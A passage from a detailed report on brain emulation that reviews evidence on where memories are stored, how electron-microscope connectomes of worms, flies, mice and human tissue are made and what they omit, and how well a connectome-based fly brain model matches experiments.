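A better objection is that the brain's activity may not have stopped. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that 75 to 88 percent of patients still have EEG activity at 20 °C. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* reports that the EEG goes silent at temperatures from 7.2 to 23.1 °C, with an average of 13.6 °C. Stopping the blood supply should then silence any remaining activity, but few studies have recorded this.

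In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of consciousness in 36 patients while their circulation was stopped. Only nine had usable EEG recordings. Six of these were flat during the arrest and three showed slow delta waves, which Ross and colleagues took as a possible sign of consciousness. All three had been flat just before the blood stopped and were flat again after it returned. It would be strange for a brain to become active only while it had no blood supply, so electrical interference seems at least as likely. The team also played the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones during the arrest. Nobody remembered them. When asked to name any three fruits, three of 35 patients named those, but many people would name them anyway, and there was no comparison group.

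A few neurons may still fire during a flat EEG, because scalp electrodes pick up only the summed signals of many neurons. But it is hard to believe that so little firing could maintain a lifetime's memories for half an hour. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, in *What are memories made of?*, conclude that long-term memory probably does not need sustained activity, and add that established memories also survive a temporary block on making new proteins. This suggests that an emulation could start from a generic quiet state, without the original brain's exact voltages, though whatever the person was thinking about at the time would be lost.

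In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015), Vita-More and Barranco trained tiny worms to respond to a smell, then vitrified them (cooled them into a glass-like solid). After being revived, the worms still responded to the smell. Almost nothing moves in a vitrified worm, so the memory must have been in its structure. But that structure includes every molecule in the worm, and an electron microscope records far less.

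### Switching a memory on with light

Engram researchers try to find out which parts of the structure matter. Their basic method relies on c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on when they have recently been very active. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, bred and treated mice so that any neuron in the dentate gyrus (part of the hippocampus) that switched on c-fos would also make a light-sensitive channel. A drug in the mice's food prevented this labelling, so the researchers could choose when it happened by taking the drug away.

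They let the mice get used to one box, removed the drug, and gave them electric shocks to the feet in a different box. This labelled the neurons that were active while the mice learned to fear the second box. Back in the first box, where they had never been shocked, the mice behaved normally until light from an optical fibre switched the labelled neurons on. They then froze, as frightened mice do. The light did not cause freezing in mice whose neurons had been labelled during a visit without shocks.

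In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) labelled the neurons that were active while mice were in a harmless box, then switched those neurons on while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice later froze in the harmless box.

So activating these neurons can trigger a memory. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether the memory is stored inside the neurons or in the connections between them. Activating a neuron also sets off activity in the cells it connects to, and freezing shows only that the mouse is afraid.

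In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (2015), Ryan, Roy and colleagues looked for the physical change. They labelled the neurons of a fear memory as before, but injected some of the mice with anisomycin, which stops cells making proteins, immediately after training. A day later, the labelled neurons had stronger synapses and more spines than their unlabelled neighbours in the untreated mice, but not in the drugged mice. The drugged mice also froze much less when returned to the box where they had been shocked, so by the usual standard they had forgotten.

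Yet when light switched on their labelled neurons, the drugged mice froze as much as the untreated ones. The memory was still there, but without the strengthened synapses, the box could not bring it back. Ryan and colleagues also found that labelled neurons in the dentate gyrus were especially likely to connect to labelled neurons in the next part of the hippocampus, and that this was still true after the drug. They proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, and that stronger synapses make it accessible.

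The drug may instead have only weakened the memory. Bright light makes many neurons fire at once, which could push a signal through synapses too weak to respond to an ordinary reminder. A follow-up study, *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (Roy et al., 2017), fits either account. Light still evoked the fear eight days after training, but gentler stimulation worked less well in the amnesic mice. When the researchers made the labelled neurons produce more of a protein that promotes spine growth, the box alone could frighten the mice again.

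On both accounts, a good structural scan would have captured the memory, because it would record the connections and the sizes of the synapses. An accurate emulation of one of these mice would also be amnesic, and researchers would have to know which model neurons to stimulate to discover that it had the memory.

Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, labelled the neurons that were active while mice learned, then used electron microscopy to reconstruct a later stage of the hippocampal pathway. The labelled neurons showed no strong preference for connecting to one another. Instead, more of their output terminals contacted several spines at once, and some of their synapses had grown. Other researchers are testing the hypothesis that such neurons preferentially connect to one another in a pathway from the hippocampus to the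 amygdala, a region involved in fear, in a study that the *Memory Decoding Journal Club* discussed in March 2026. The hypothesis may hold in some pathways and fail in others. Learning left visible changes in the tissue, but these are average differences between groups of cells, and nobody could tell from them what a mouse had learned.

### Changing the synapses

If synapses store memories, weakening the right ones should remove a memory and strengthening them should bring it back. Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) removed and restored a memory in rats this way in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*. LTD (long-term depression) is the lasting weakening of synapses, and LTP (long-term potentiation) is their lasting strengthening.

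The rats had learned to press a lever for a reward. The researchers used light instead of a sound to stimulate the nerve fibres that carry sound signals into the amygdala, and paired the light with a shock. Afterwards the light alone made the rats stop pressing. The researchers then stimulated the same fibres with 900 slow pulses, one a second, a pattern known to weaken synapses. The next day the rats ignored the light. Rapid bursts, which strengthen synapses, restored the fear, and another round of slow pulses removed it. Rapid bursts had no effect on rats that had never learned the association, so strengthening the pathway was not enough by itself to cause fear.

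That experiment changed a whole bundle of fibres, whereas Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015), in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, targeted individual spines. Mice practised balancing on a rotating rod, and the spines that had recently grown in their motor cortex took up a protein that makes spines shrink under blue light. When the light shrank them, the mice lost much of what they had learned. Shrinking spines in the same area that had grown during a different task did not have this effect. This is about the most direct evidence available, and an electron microscope can measure spine size.

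The same type of synapse may be involved in other kinds of memory. Hayworth (2019), in *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*, notes that in current models, learning in the hippocampus, cortex, amygdala and striatum (which is important for habits and skills) depends on lasting changes at synapses on spines. He considers the evidence compelling but "nowhere near sufficient" to prove that a map of synapses would capture a person's memories.

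The variety of regions involved in memory affects how much of a brain to copy. *Cognition Without Cortex* (2025), a conference abstract, describes mice that lack both cortex and hippocampus. They were slow to solve their first maze but remembered the solution long term. A scan that covered only the regions best known for memory could therefore miss much of what an animal remembers.

### Stores that a scan might miss

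The psychologist Randy Gallistel doubts that synapses store long-term memories. In *The Coding Question* (2017), he argues that animals remember quantities, such as how long after a signal food arrives, and that the brain must store them in a form it can use in later calculations. A synapse's strength depends on the interval between two events, how many times they occurred together and how far apart the repetitions were, so nobody could work out the interval from the strength, just as nobody can recover two numbers from their sum. Gallistel thinks molecules inside the neuron store the numbers. The usual reply is that many synapses could together represent a quantity that none of them represents alone.

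The best evidence on his side comes from ferrets. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum normally fire all the time. If a signal repeatedly comes a fixed interval before a puff of air to the eye, the cells learn to pause at the right moment, which helps time a blink. Most theories attribute the timing to the surrounding network. Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, bypassed the network by electrically stimulating the fibres that feed directly into the cell. This removed any information about time from the input, and they also blocked the neighbouring inhibitory neurons with a drug. The cells still learned pauses that matched the interval, so something in the cell itself was keeping time. Hayworth cites the result as a possible exception to the synaptic account. The group later found that drugs blocking one type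 of receptor, mGluR7, abolished the learned pause. This suggests where to look for the mechanism but does not show how the cell stores the duration.

An ordinary electron-microscope scan would probably miss such a store, but including it need not make the file much larger. Recording an interval of up to a second to the nearest millisecond takes ten bits. One such number for every neuron in a human brain would add about 108 gigabytes to the half petabyte of wiring data, and one for every synapse would add 125 terabytes. But nobody knows which molecule to measure, and recording all of them to be safe would take vastly more space.

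RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions, is another candidate. Bédécarrats and colleagues (2018) gave sea slugs electric shocks until a touch made them withdraw for much longer than usual. They then injected RNA from these slugs into slugs that had never been shocked, and those slugs began to overreact too. The title, *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization in Untrained Aplysia*, claims more than the experiment showed. The RNA could have made the slugs jumpier in general by making their neurons more excitable, and no one has transferred a memory of a particular place or event this way.

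Genes may instead control whether a memory is accessible. In *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, Coda and colleagues (2025) altered the chemical packaging around a single gene, Arc, in neurons that mice had used to learn a fear. Silencing the gene reduced the fear, and activating it increased the fear. The state of one gene can hardly contain the details of a memory, but an emulation that left it out might recall too much or too little. Electron microscopy doesn't show which genes are active. Chemical preservation may keep that information in the tissue, where a molecular scan could detect it.

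A different kind of proposal is that persistent proteins would explain how synapses stay strong. Most proteins in a synapse last for days or weeks, while memories can last for decades. Todd Sacktor and others had long suspected that an enzyme called PKMζ maintains synaptic strength, but in 2013 two groups found that mice without it could still remember. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, offered a way to reconcile this finding with a role for PKMζ. In normal mice, a second protein, KIBRA, holds PKMζ at strengthened synapses. Drugs that kept the two apart disrupted a memory of which part of an arena to avoid, even when the memory was a month old. The same drugs had no effect in mice without PKMζ, which apparently rely on related enzymes. New copies of the proteins can replace old ones while the pair stays in place.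 Neurons can also build proteins close to their synapses. Four scientists shared the 2026 Kavli Prize in Neuroscience for discovering this, as Brodsky (2026) reports in *The discovery that changed how scientists think about memory*.

A structural scan would not show KIBRA or PKMζ, but an emulation may not need them to preserve old memories. If their function is to keep a synapse strong, a scan could record the result by measuring the synapse's size, and the number stored in the computer would stay the same until something changed it. The emulation might still need the proteins to form new memories properly.

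Some neurons are surrounded by a mesh of sugars and proteins called a perineuronal net. Roger Tsien proposed in 2013 that holes in this net, which lasts much longer than most proteins, mark where strong synapses belong. In *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure*, Gogolla and colleagues (2009) dissolved the nets in the amygdala of adult mice before teaching them to fear a sound by pairing it with shocks. Playing the sound without shocks could then remove the fear permanently, whereas it normally tends to return. The nets evidently protect memories, but whether they also store them is still speculation. Standard electron-microscope stains show the nets poorly, though a synapse occupying a hole would still be visible.

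Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that several of these mechanisms could hold the same information. If so, a scan could miss one of them and still capture the memory.

### Reading a memory from a map

In all the engram experiments, the researchers knew what the animal had learned and had a living brain to test. A harder test would give a preserved brain and a map of its synapses to a team that had never seen the animal. The team would have to work out something the animal had learned before checking the answer.

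The Aspirational Neuroscience campaign, which Hayworth runs, offers $100,000 for the first decoding of a "non-trivial" memory, or other learned function, from a static map of synaptic connectivity alone, and smaller awards for progress. Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation hopes to make preservation available to dying patients, so it has an interest in such decoding being possible. But in his founding document he accepts that it may not be, and says that would be a reason to develop maps that include molecules.

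Four papers won $25,000 each in November 2025, but none met the conditions for the main prize, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). In January 2026, the organisers were still asking what a study of one hippocampal region would need in order to win, according to an announcement for *Structure and function of the hippocampal CA3 module*. No one seems to have won the main prize by late 2026.

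Part of the difficulty is deciding which memories count as non-trivial. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues give the route through a maze and a password as examples. Telling a trained animal from an untrained one would yield only one bit of information. Several experts favoured using the zebra finch, a songbird, at a November 2025 panel discussion recorded in Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025). A young male copies an adult's song and sings it, nearly unchanged, for the rest of its life. Michał Januszewski of Google Research said he would be impressed if someone could look at a bird's brain map and say that its song had four syllables of particular lengths. Another panellist wanted to tell apart several memories within one animal, which is difficult in a bird that learns only one song.

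Scoring such a test is fairly easy. Suppose a team had to match maps of eight finches' brains to recordings of their eight songs. There are 40,320 possible matchings, so a perfect score would be very unlikely by luck and would show that the team had read about 15 bits of information from the maps. That would be a remarkable achievement, but 15 bits is a tiny fraction of the billion bits that Landauer thought a person remembers.

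The panellists expected trouble even with a complete map of a mouse's brain. Helene Schmidt, who maps the hippocampus, said that researchers would first have to narrow down which connections to examine. Brains also differ for reasons unrelated to memory, and errors in the map add to the differences. It is also unclear how precisely each synapse needs to be measured, though one panellist suggested that classifying synapses as large or small might be enough. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops mapping tools, described a light-microscope method that shows neurons' shapes and identifies 24 proteins in the same tissue, which would help if some of the information is molecular.

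Researchers have begun mapping the finch brain. *A Zebra Finch Basal Ganglia, and an Afternoon*, a researcher's blog post, describes a new map of 8,500 neurons and 20 million synapses from one bird, in a region involved in learning songs. Another group plans to map a small auditory area at two stages of learning, according to *Connectome Analysis Methods for a Neural Circuit Central to Imitation Learning*. One popular theory holds that a chain of neurons, in which each group sets off the next, controls the song's timing. If so, the timing would be unusually easy to read from the wiring. A panellist guessed that no such chain exists. The Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology's *Circuits of Birdsong* says researchers do not clearly understand how wiring encodes behaviour "even for the simplest behaviors".

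Decoding a bird's song from the map would show that the map contains at least that memory. A failure would be less informative, because the memory could lie somewhere else, the map could have too many errors, or the team might not know how to read it. In that last case, an emulation could still reproduce the song.

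## What brain maps record and what they leave out

The thinnest nerve fibres in a brain are about 50 nanometres wide, and an ordinary light microscope blurs together anything less than about 250 nanometres apart. Nearly every map that shows single synapses therefore comes from an electron microscope. Electron microscopy is so slow that complete maps exist only for very small animals.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

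The largest map of human brain tissue shows how the method works. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps a piece of cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a diseased area underneath. The researchers quickly preserved the tissue with chemicals and stained it with heavy metals, which make the outlines of cells visible under an electron microscope. They set it in resin, cut it into 5,019 sections averaging 33.9 nanometres thick, and collected them on tape. A microscope with 61 electron beams then imaged every section at four nanometres per pixel.

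Thin sections shift and distort, so software first warped each image to line up with its neighbours. A neural network then filled in the cells one by one, starting from a point inside each cell and spreading outwards until it reached the membrane. This produced fragments of cells, and software then joined the fragments that seemed to belong together.

Most of the false joins came from the last step, joining the fragments into cells. People later checked 104 cells by hand and found that only 13 of their 365,404 fragments wrongly combined two objects. The team tried both bold and cautious joining. The bold version needed 400 corrections per cell to separate pieces that had been wrongly joined and 238 to connect pieces that belonged together. The cautious version needed 257 and 504. Either way, a person had to make more than 600 corrections per cell.

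Software that traces nerve fibres through images of thin brain sections can be very accurate from one image to the next and still lose a fibre several times, because each fibre crosses so many sections. If the sections are 20 nanometres thick, a fibre that runs straight down through one millimetre of tissue crosses 50,000 of them. Software that follows it correctly from one image to the next 99.99 percent of the time will lose it about five times.

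The software also has to find the synapses. In the human sample, it missed 11 percent of excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35 percent of inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. An emulation built from the uncorrected map would have too little inhibition, and real brains with too little inhibition are prone to seizures. Shapson-Coe and colleagues could estimate the true totals from the error rates, but those totals don't show where the missing synapses are.

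### The largest maps so far

The first connectome, published in 1986, was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues traced the neurons through printed images with coloured pens. The project took about 15 years and combined images from several worms. Researchers have since made about ten more worm maps, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and found that even genetically identical worms differ in some synapses.

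| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Neurons corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, nervous system | 1986 | 300 | about 5,000 | all (traced by hand) |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | all |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | millions | all |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | about 1,700 |
| Human, 1 mm³ of cortex | 2024 | about 16,000 | 150 million | 104 |

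*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents a map of a female fly's brain. Correcting the map took about 33 person-years, and FlyWire, the online project that organised the work, credits hundreds of contributors, including volunteers from outside science.

Even this map is missing more than half of the synapses. Software detected about 130 million in the images, but only 54.5 million connect two identified neurons. Most of the others lead to small branches that nobody has attached to a neuron. One fly neuron often contacts another at several synapses, so the map will usually still show that the two are connected. In most of their analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues counted two neurons as connected only if they shared at least five synapses, which left 2.7 million connections. This threshold is a sensible way to avoid false connections when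 studying how flies work in general, but it is less suitable for copying one particular fly, whose weak connections may also do something.

A comparison of one fly's brain map with an earlier, partial map of another fly found that strong connections largely agreed. However, the principal neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and remembering smells, varied a lot. Some of that variation may be an accident of growth, but it makes one fly's map a poor guide for emulating another's mushroom body, where the animal's own memories are likely to be.

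The male fly's map appeared in September 2026. Janelia Research Campus describes it in *Male CNS Connectome* as the first finished connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The brain and nerve cord came from one animal with its neck intact, so researchers can follow a pathway from the eyes to the legs. The work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

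No mammal has a whole-brain map at this level of detail. Several teams have imaged the entire brain of a larval zebrafish and are still correcting the results. The mouse sample, from the MICrONS project, measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres, according to *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit*. That is about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain, and by January 2025 people had corrected about 1.4 percent of the sample's neurons.

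The human sample has a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the sample is 0.0000875 percent of a brain, or one part in 1.14 million. *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*, in Scientific American, rounds this to one-millionth. Zanichelli and colleagues give both 0.00007 percent and 0.000001 percent. The first figure is about right for a large brain, but the second is nearly 90 times too small, probably because someone wrote one-millionth as a decimal and then added a percent sign.

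The share of neurons is even smaller, about one in five million, because most human neurons are in the densely packed cerebellum. The 104 corrected cells are about one in 830 million of the brain's neurons. Reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each corrected cell. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take 150 million person-years.

The tissue may not be entirely typical. It looked normal under a light microscope, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not rule out subtle effects of epilepsy or the drugs used to treat it. The sample's blood vessels have also collapsed, and parts of the support cells around them have swollen.

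### Why the images are so much bigger than the model

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. Dividing it into cubes ten nanometres across gives 5×10¹⁷ cubes, and at two bytes each the images take up one exabyte. The same calculation for a human brain gives 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, depending on its size. This is fairly close to the 1.6 zettabytes obtained by scaling up the 1.4 petabytes of data from the human sample to a whole brain.

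The wiring would fit into about half a petabyte, nearly five million times less than the images. A scan would contain about 12 million cubes, or 24 megabytes, for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. The wiring file would need only about five bytes per synapse, mostly for the synapse's address.

Almost all of the 24 megabytes are needed to find out which neurons a synapse connects. The software has to follow fibres through thousands of images, and the membrane has to be clear in every one. Once the software reaches the cell body, a single number identifying the neuron can replace all those images.

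Tracing leaves out some of the detail in the images, and nobody knows which of it an emulation will need, so deleting the images afterward would be risky. Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep enough of the raw data to show small structures such as synaptic vesicles.

The best compression method shrinks the images 128-fold, which would reduce those of a whole mouse brain to about eight petabytes. Software could still trace neurons in the compressed images, which is the right test for a wiring diagram, but they may have lost some clues to a synapse's strength. Using 25-nanometre cubes would also make the files about 16 times smaller, though researchers usually want cubes of 10 to 20 nanometres to identify synapses reliably.

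### What it costs to map a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, including preparation, imaging and correction. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

Mammalian neurons are also harder to trace. A complicated mouse neuron can need 40 hours of correction, which would cost $400 at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders charge. An AI system called PATHFINDER, described in 2025, made correction 84 times faster on high-quality images. If it sped up work on these neurons as much, each would cost about $5 to correct, and correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $410 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because most human neurons are much simpler than these mouse neurons, which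 are among the hardest to trace.

Better software would not make the microscopes faster, however. Imaging one mouse brain would take twenty 91-beam microscopes about four years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that a human brain would take 30,000 electron microscopes a decade. The SYNAPSE consortium plans to image an entire human brain sooner using X-rays, but at a resolution of 300 nanometres. Its images would show cells and long-range fibres but not individual synapses, so they could not provide the wiring diagram that an emulation needs.

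### What the images do not show

Shape alone can reveal some of the molecular information that electron microscopy misses. For the female fly, researchers trained software to predict which of six neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, each neuron releases. The predictions are accurate overall, though the prediction for any single synapse may be wrong. Dorkenwald and colleagues combined the predictions for all of a neuron's synapses by assuming that each neuron releases only one of the six, which is not true of every fly neuron.

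A neurotransmitter's effect depends on the receptors that detect it. Glutamate mostly excites neurons in mammals, but Dorkenwald and colleagues assume that it inhibits them in the fly. Ordinary electron-microscope images don't show which receptors a synapse has. They also don't show which ion channels a neuron has or where they are, and differences in these channels could make two neurons with the same shape and connections respond differently to the same input.

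The fly map also leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between neurons through channels called gap junctions. The gap between the two cells is only about two nanometres wide, and Dorkenwald and colleagues say identifying these synapses will require sharper images.

Leaving out neuropeptides is a bigger problem. These small signalling molecules can drift away from the neuron that releases them and affect cells it has no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 kinds. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, partly because of signalling outside synapses. So even a perfect map of the worm's synapses would not have been enough to predict how activity spreads among its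 300 neurons.

The images also don't record the brain's electrical state, though long-term memories probably don't depend on it. A single scan can't show how a synapse's strength will change with experience, so modellers have to get that rule from experiments on living tissue.

### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy can show some of the molecules that electron-microscope scans leave out. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that bonds to it, then add water, which makes the gel swell and stretch the tissue evenly in every direction. Structures that were too small to see with a light microscope become visible. Researchers can also mark particular proteins with glowing labels, which a light microscope can detect but which are hard to use in an ordinary electron-microscope scan.

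In 2025 researchers used a method called LICONN to expand mouse brain tissue about 16-fold, enough to show details about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth. Its tracing was about as accurate as that of the best electron-microscope projects, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Labels in the same images distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses and marked gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of support cell. The LICONN team also trained software to predict some of the labels from the tissue's structure, so later projects might not need to stain for every protein.

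LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, but the microscope was an ordinary one and faster designs exist. Increasing the number of proteins labelled may be harder. A related method has labelled more than 20 in one specimen, a small fraction of those found at synapses, and each round of staining adds time.

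E11 Bio has another use for expansion, making tracing errors easier to fix. In its method, PRISM, viruses carry genes into a living mouse's neurons, and each neuron makes its own combination of up to 18 marker proteins. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if hundreds of micrometres of fibre are missing between them. The markers made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

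Eighteen proteins give 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations, far fewer than the number of neurons in a brain. But two neurons with the same combination are a problem only if the software might confuse them. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million neurons in a human brain, or roughly one in 8,000, would share a combination with a neuron they connect to. The software could resolve many of those cases by checking where the fragments are.

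Getting the genes into the neurons is a bigger obstacle. One of the better viruses that can reach the brain through the bloodstream enters only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. The neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so the method won't work on a brain that is already preserved. A person who wanted this kind of scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain before they died.

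## Whether simulations built from wiring diagrams reproduce brain activity

To run a connectome as a model, researchers have to add a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs. If the wiring mostly determines brain activity, even a crude rule should make the model's activity resemble the animal's. Worms, flies and larval zebrafish are small enough for researchers to check this in detail.

### The worm

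The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest case, since it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had their wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has built a faithful emulation. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on emulation at MIT, argues in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that this shows wiring alone is not enough. The argument is weaker than it seems, because modellers could have had all the wiring they needed but chosen the wrong rules for how the neurons behave.

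A more direct test is to activate one neuron and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, ran the light-stimulation experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. They held each worm still under a microscope and activated a different neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, while recording the others. By pooling data from 113 worms, they covered two-thirds of the possible pairs of neurons in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

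Neurons directly connected to the activated neuron were more likely to respond, so the wiring matters, but many of them did not respond. Signals can also take indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues compared their measurements with a model that sends signals along every path in the connectome. They estimated from gene activity whether each connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

The wiring model's predictions had an R² below zero, which means they were worse than predicting the average response for every pair. Perfect predictions would have an R² of 1. The researchers then chose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, using only the existing connections. The fit improved but was still poor, which suggests that wrong strengths were not the only problem.

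Chemical signals that bypass synapses partly explain the mismatch between wiring and activity. In mutant worms that are bad at releasing these signals, neural activity matched the wiring somewhat better than in normal worms. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet activating it set off three types of neuron that, according to the model, should not have responded. In the mutants, those responses were weaker or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses, and they do so about as quickly as other pairs.

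The worms were not quite normal, since the genes that made the experiment possible slowed them to less than a fifth of their usual speed. The model's assumptions about how neurons respond could also be wrong. Chemicals that drift between neurons may matter less in a large brain, where they have further to travel, than in a worm one millimetre long. Still, the measured responses were better than the wiring model at predicting which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms.

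Other worm models are designed to reproduce behaviour. In a closed-loop model, the simulated neurons move a simulated body, and the movement changes the sensory input the neurons receive next. Zanichelli and colleagues report that such models now reproduce basic behaviours. Reproducing behaviour is an easier test than matching each neuron's activity, because many different networks can make a body crawl.

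Two recent studies compare worm models with Randi's measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, stimulates simulated neurons one at a time in a small network that controls forward and backward movement. Without stimulation, the network favours forward movement, as earlier research found in the worm. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from 2026, uses a wiring-based model to sort neurons into groups. These groups differ from those in Randi's measured responses, but the study and the measurements cover different sets of neurons, so they can't be compared exactly.

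### A fly brain with one fitted number

The best-known fly model is simpler than most worm models and has done better. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used 127,400 neurons from the female fly's connectome and treated each one as an identical integrate-and-fire neuron. Eon Systems later used the model in its virtual fly. The voltage v of neuron i, and the input g that it is currently receiving, change as follows:

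dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T,  dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ.

With no input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value, V_rest, of −52 millivolts. When another neuron j fires, gᵢ jumps by wⱼᵢ after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. This pulls the voltage up or down, and gᵢ then fades. The constants T (20 milliseconds) and τ (5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage and the input change, respectively. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52 millivolts, and it can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

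The connectome supplies the jumps:

wⱼᵢ = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts,

with a plus sign if neuron j is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory. Each synapse has a tiny effect. The input fades before the voltage can catch up with it, so one spike at one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive at about 160 excitatory synapses at almost the same time.

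Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the 0.275, and took the other constants from earlier work on flies. They chose 0.275 so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at roughly 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the mouthpart a fly extends to feed.

The model also makes some large assumptions. It treats every neuron as silent until something stimulates it, and assumes that each neuron either excites all of its targets or inhibits all of them. It ignores the shapes of neurons, electrical synapses and neuropeptides. It also treats glutamate as inhibitory. When the researchers made glutamate excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, although they do in real flies.

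Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. The result therefore depends on the fly's particular wiring, not just on the fitted number. However, *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a study of the fly larva, finds that the number and strength of each neuron's connections determine the overall size of the response, while the exact wiring determines where signals go.

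The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress MN9, which was unexpected because researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons with light in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis towards weak sugar water, as predicted. Strong sugar water overcame the effect in both the flies and the model.

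### What the 91 percent counts

Popular accounts give the model's accuracy as either 91 or 95 percent. The 91 percent is the share of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming that agreed with experiments. These predictions include whether a particular neuron responds to sugar and whether silencing it makes a fly less likely to extend its proboscis.

Most of the 164 predictions come from one experiment, in which the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. They then checked whether the fly lifted the part of the proboscis that MN9 controls.

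| | Fly lifted it | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. The higher figure probably comes from this result, although the paper also reports that 95 percent of predictions stayed the same when the researchers raised the fitted number by 30 percent.

Both figures make the model look better than it is, because most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. Predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87 percent. Better evidence for the model is that 10 of the 11 types it picked did lift the proboscis, while 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that did. If this experiment is excluded, the model's accuracy falls to 84 percent.

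Neither figure measures how much of a fly's behaviour or brain activity the model reproduces. Shiu and colleagues think the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and trust only broad differences between conditions.

The model also makes two errors that a better wiring diagram would not fix. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis. In the model, it has no effect, because Phantom is inhibitory and the neurons it inhibits are already silent. In a real brain, Phantom could quiet a second inhibitory neuron and so release the neurons that drive feeding. Another type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, because blocking their production in Usnea had the same effect as silencing it.

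### Training the missing numbers

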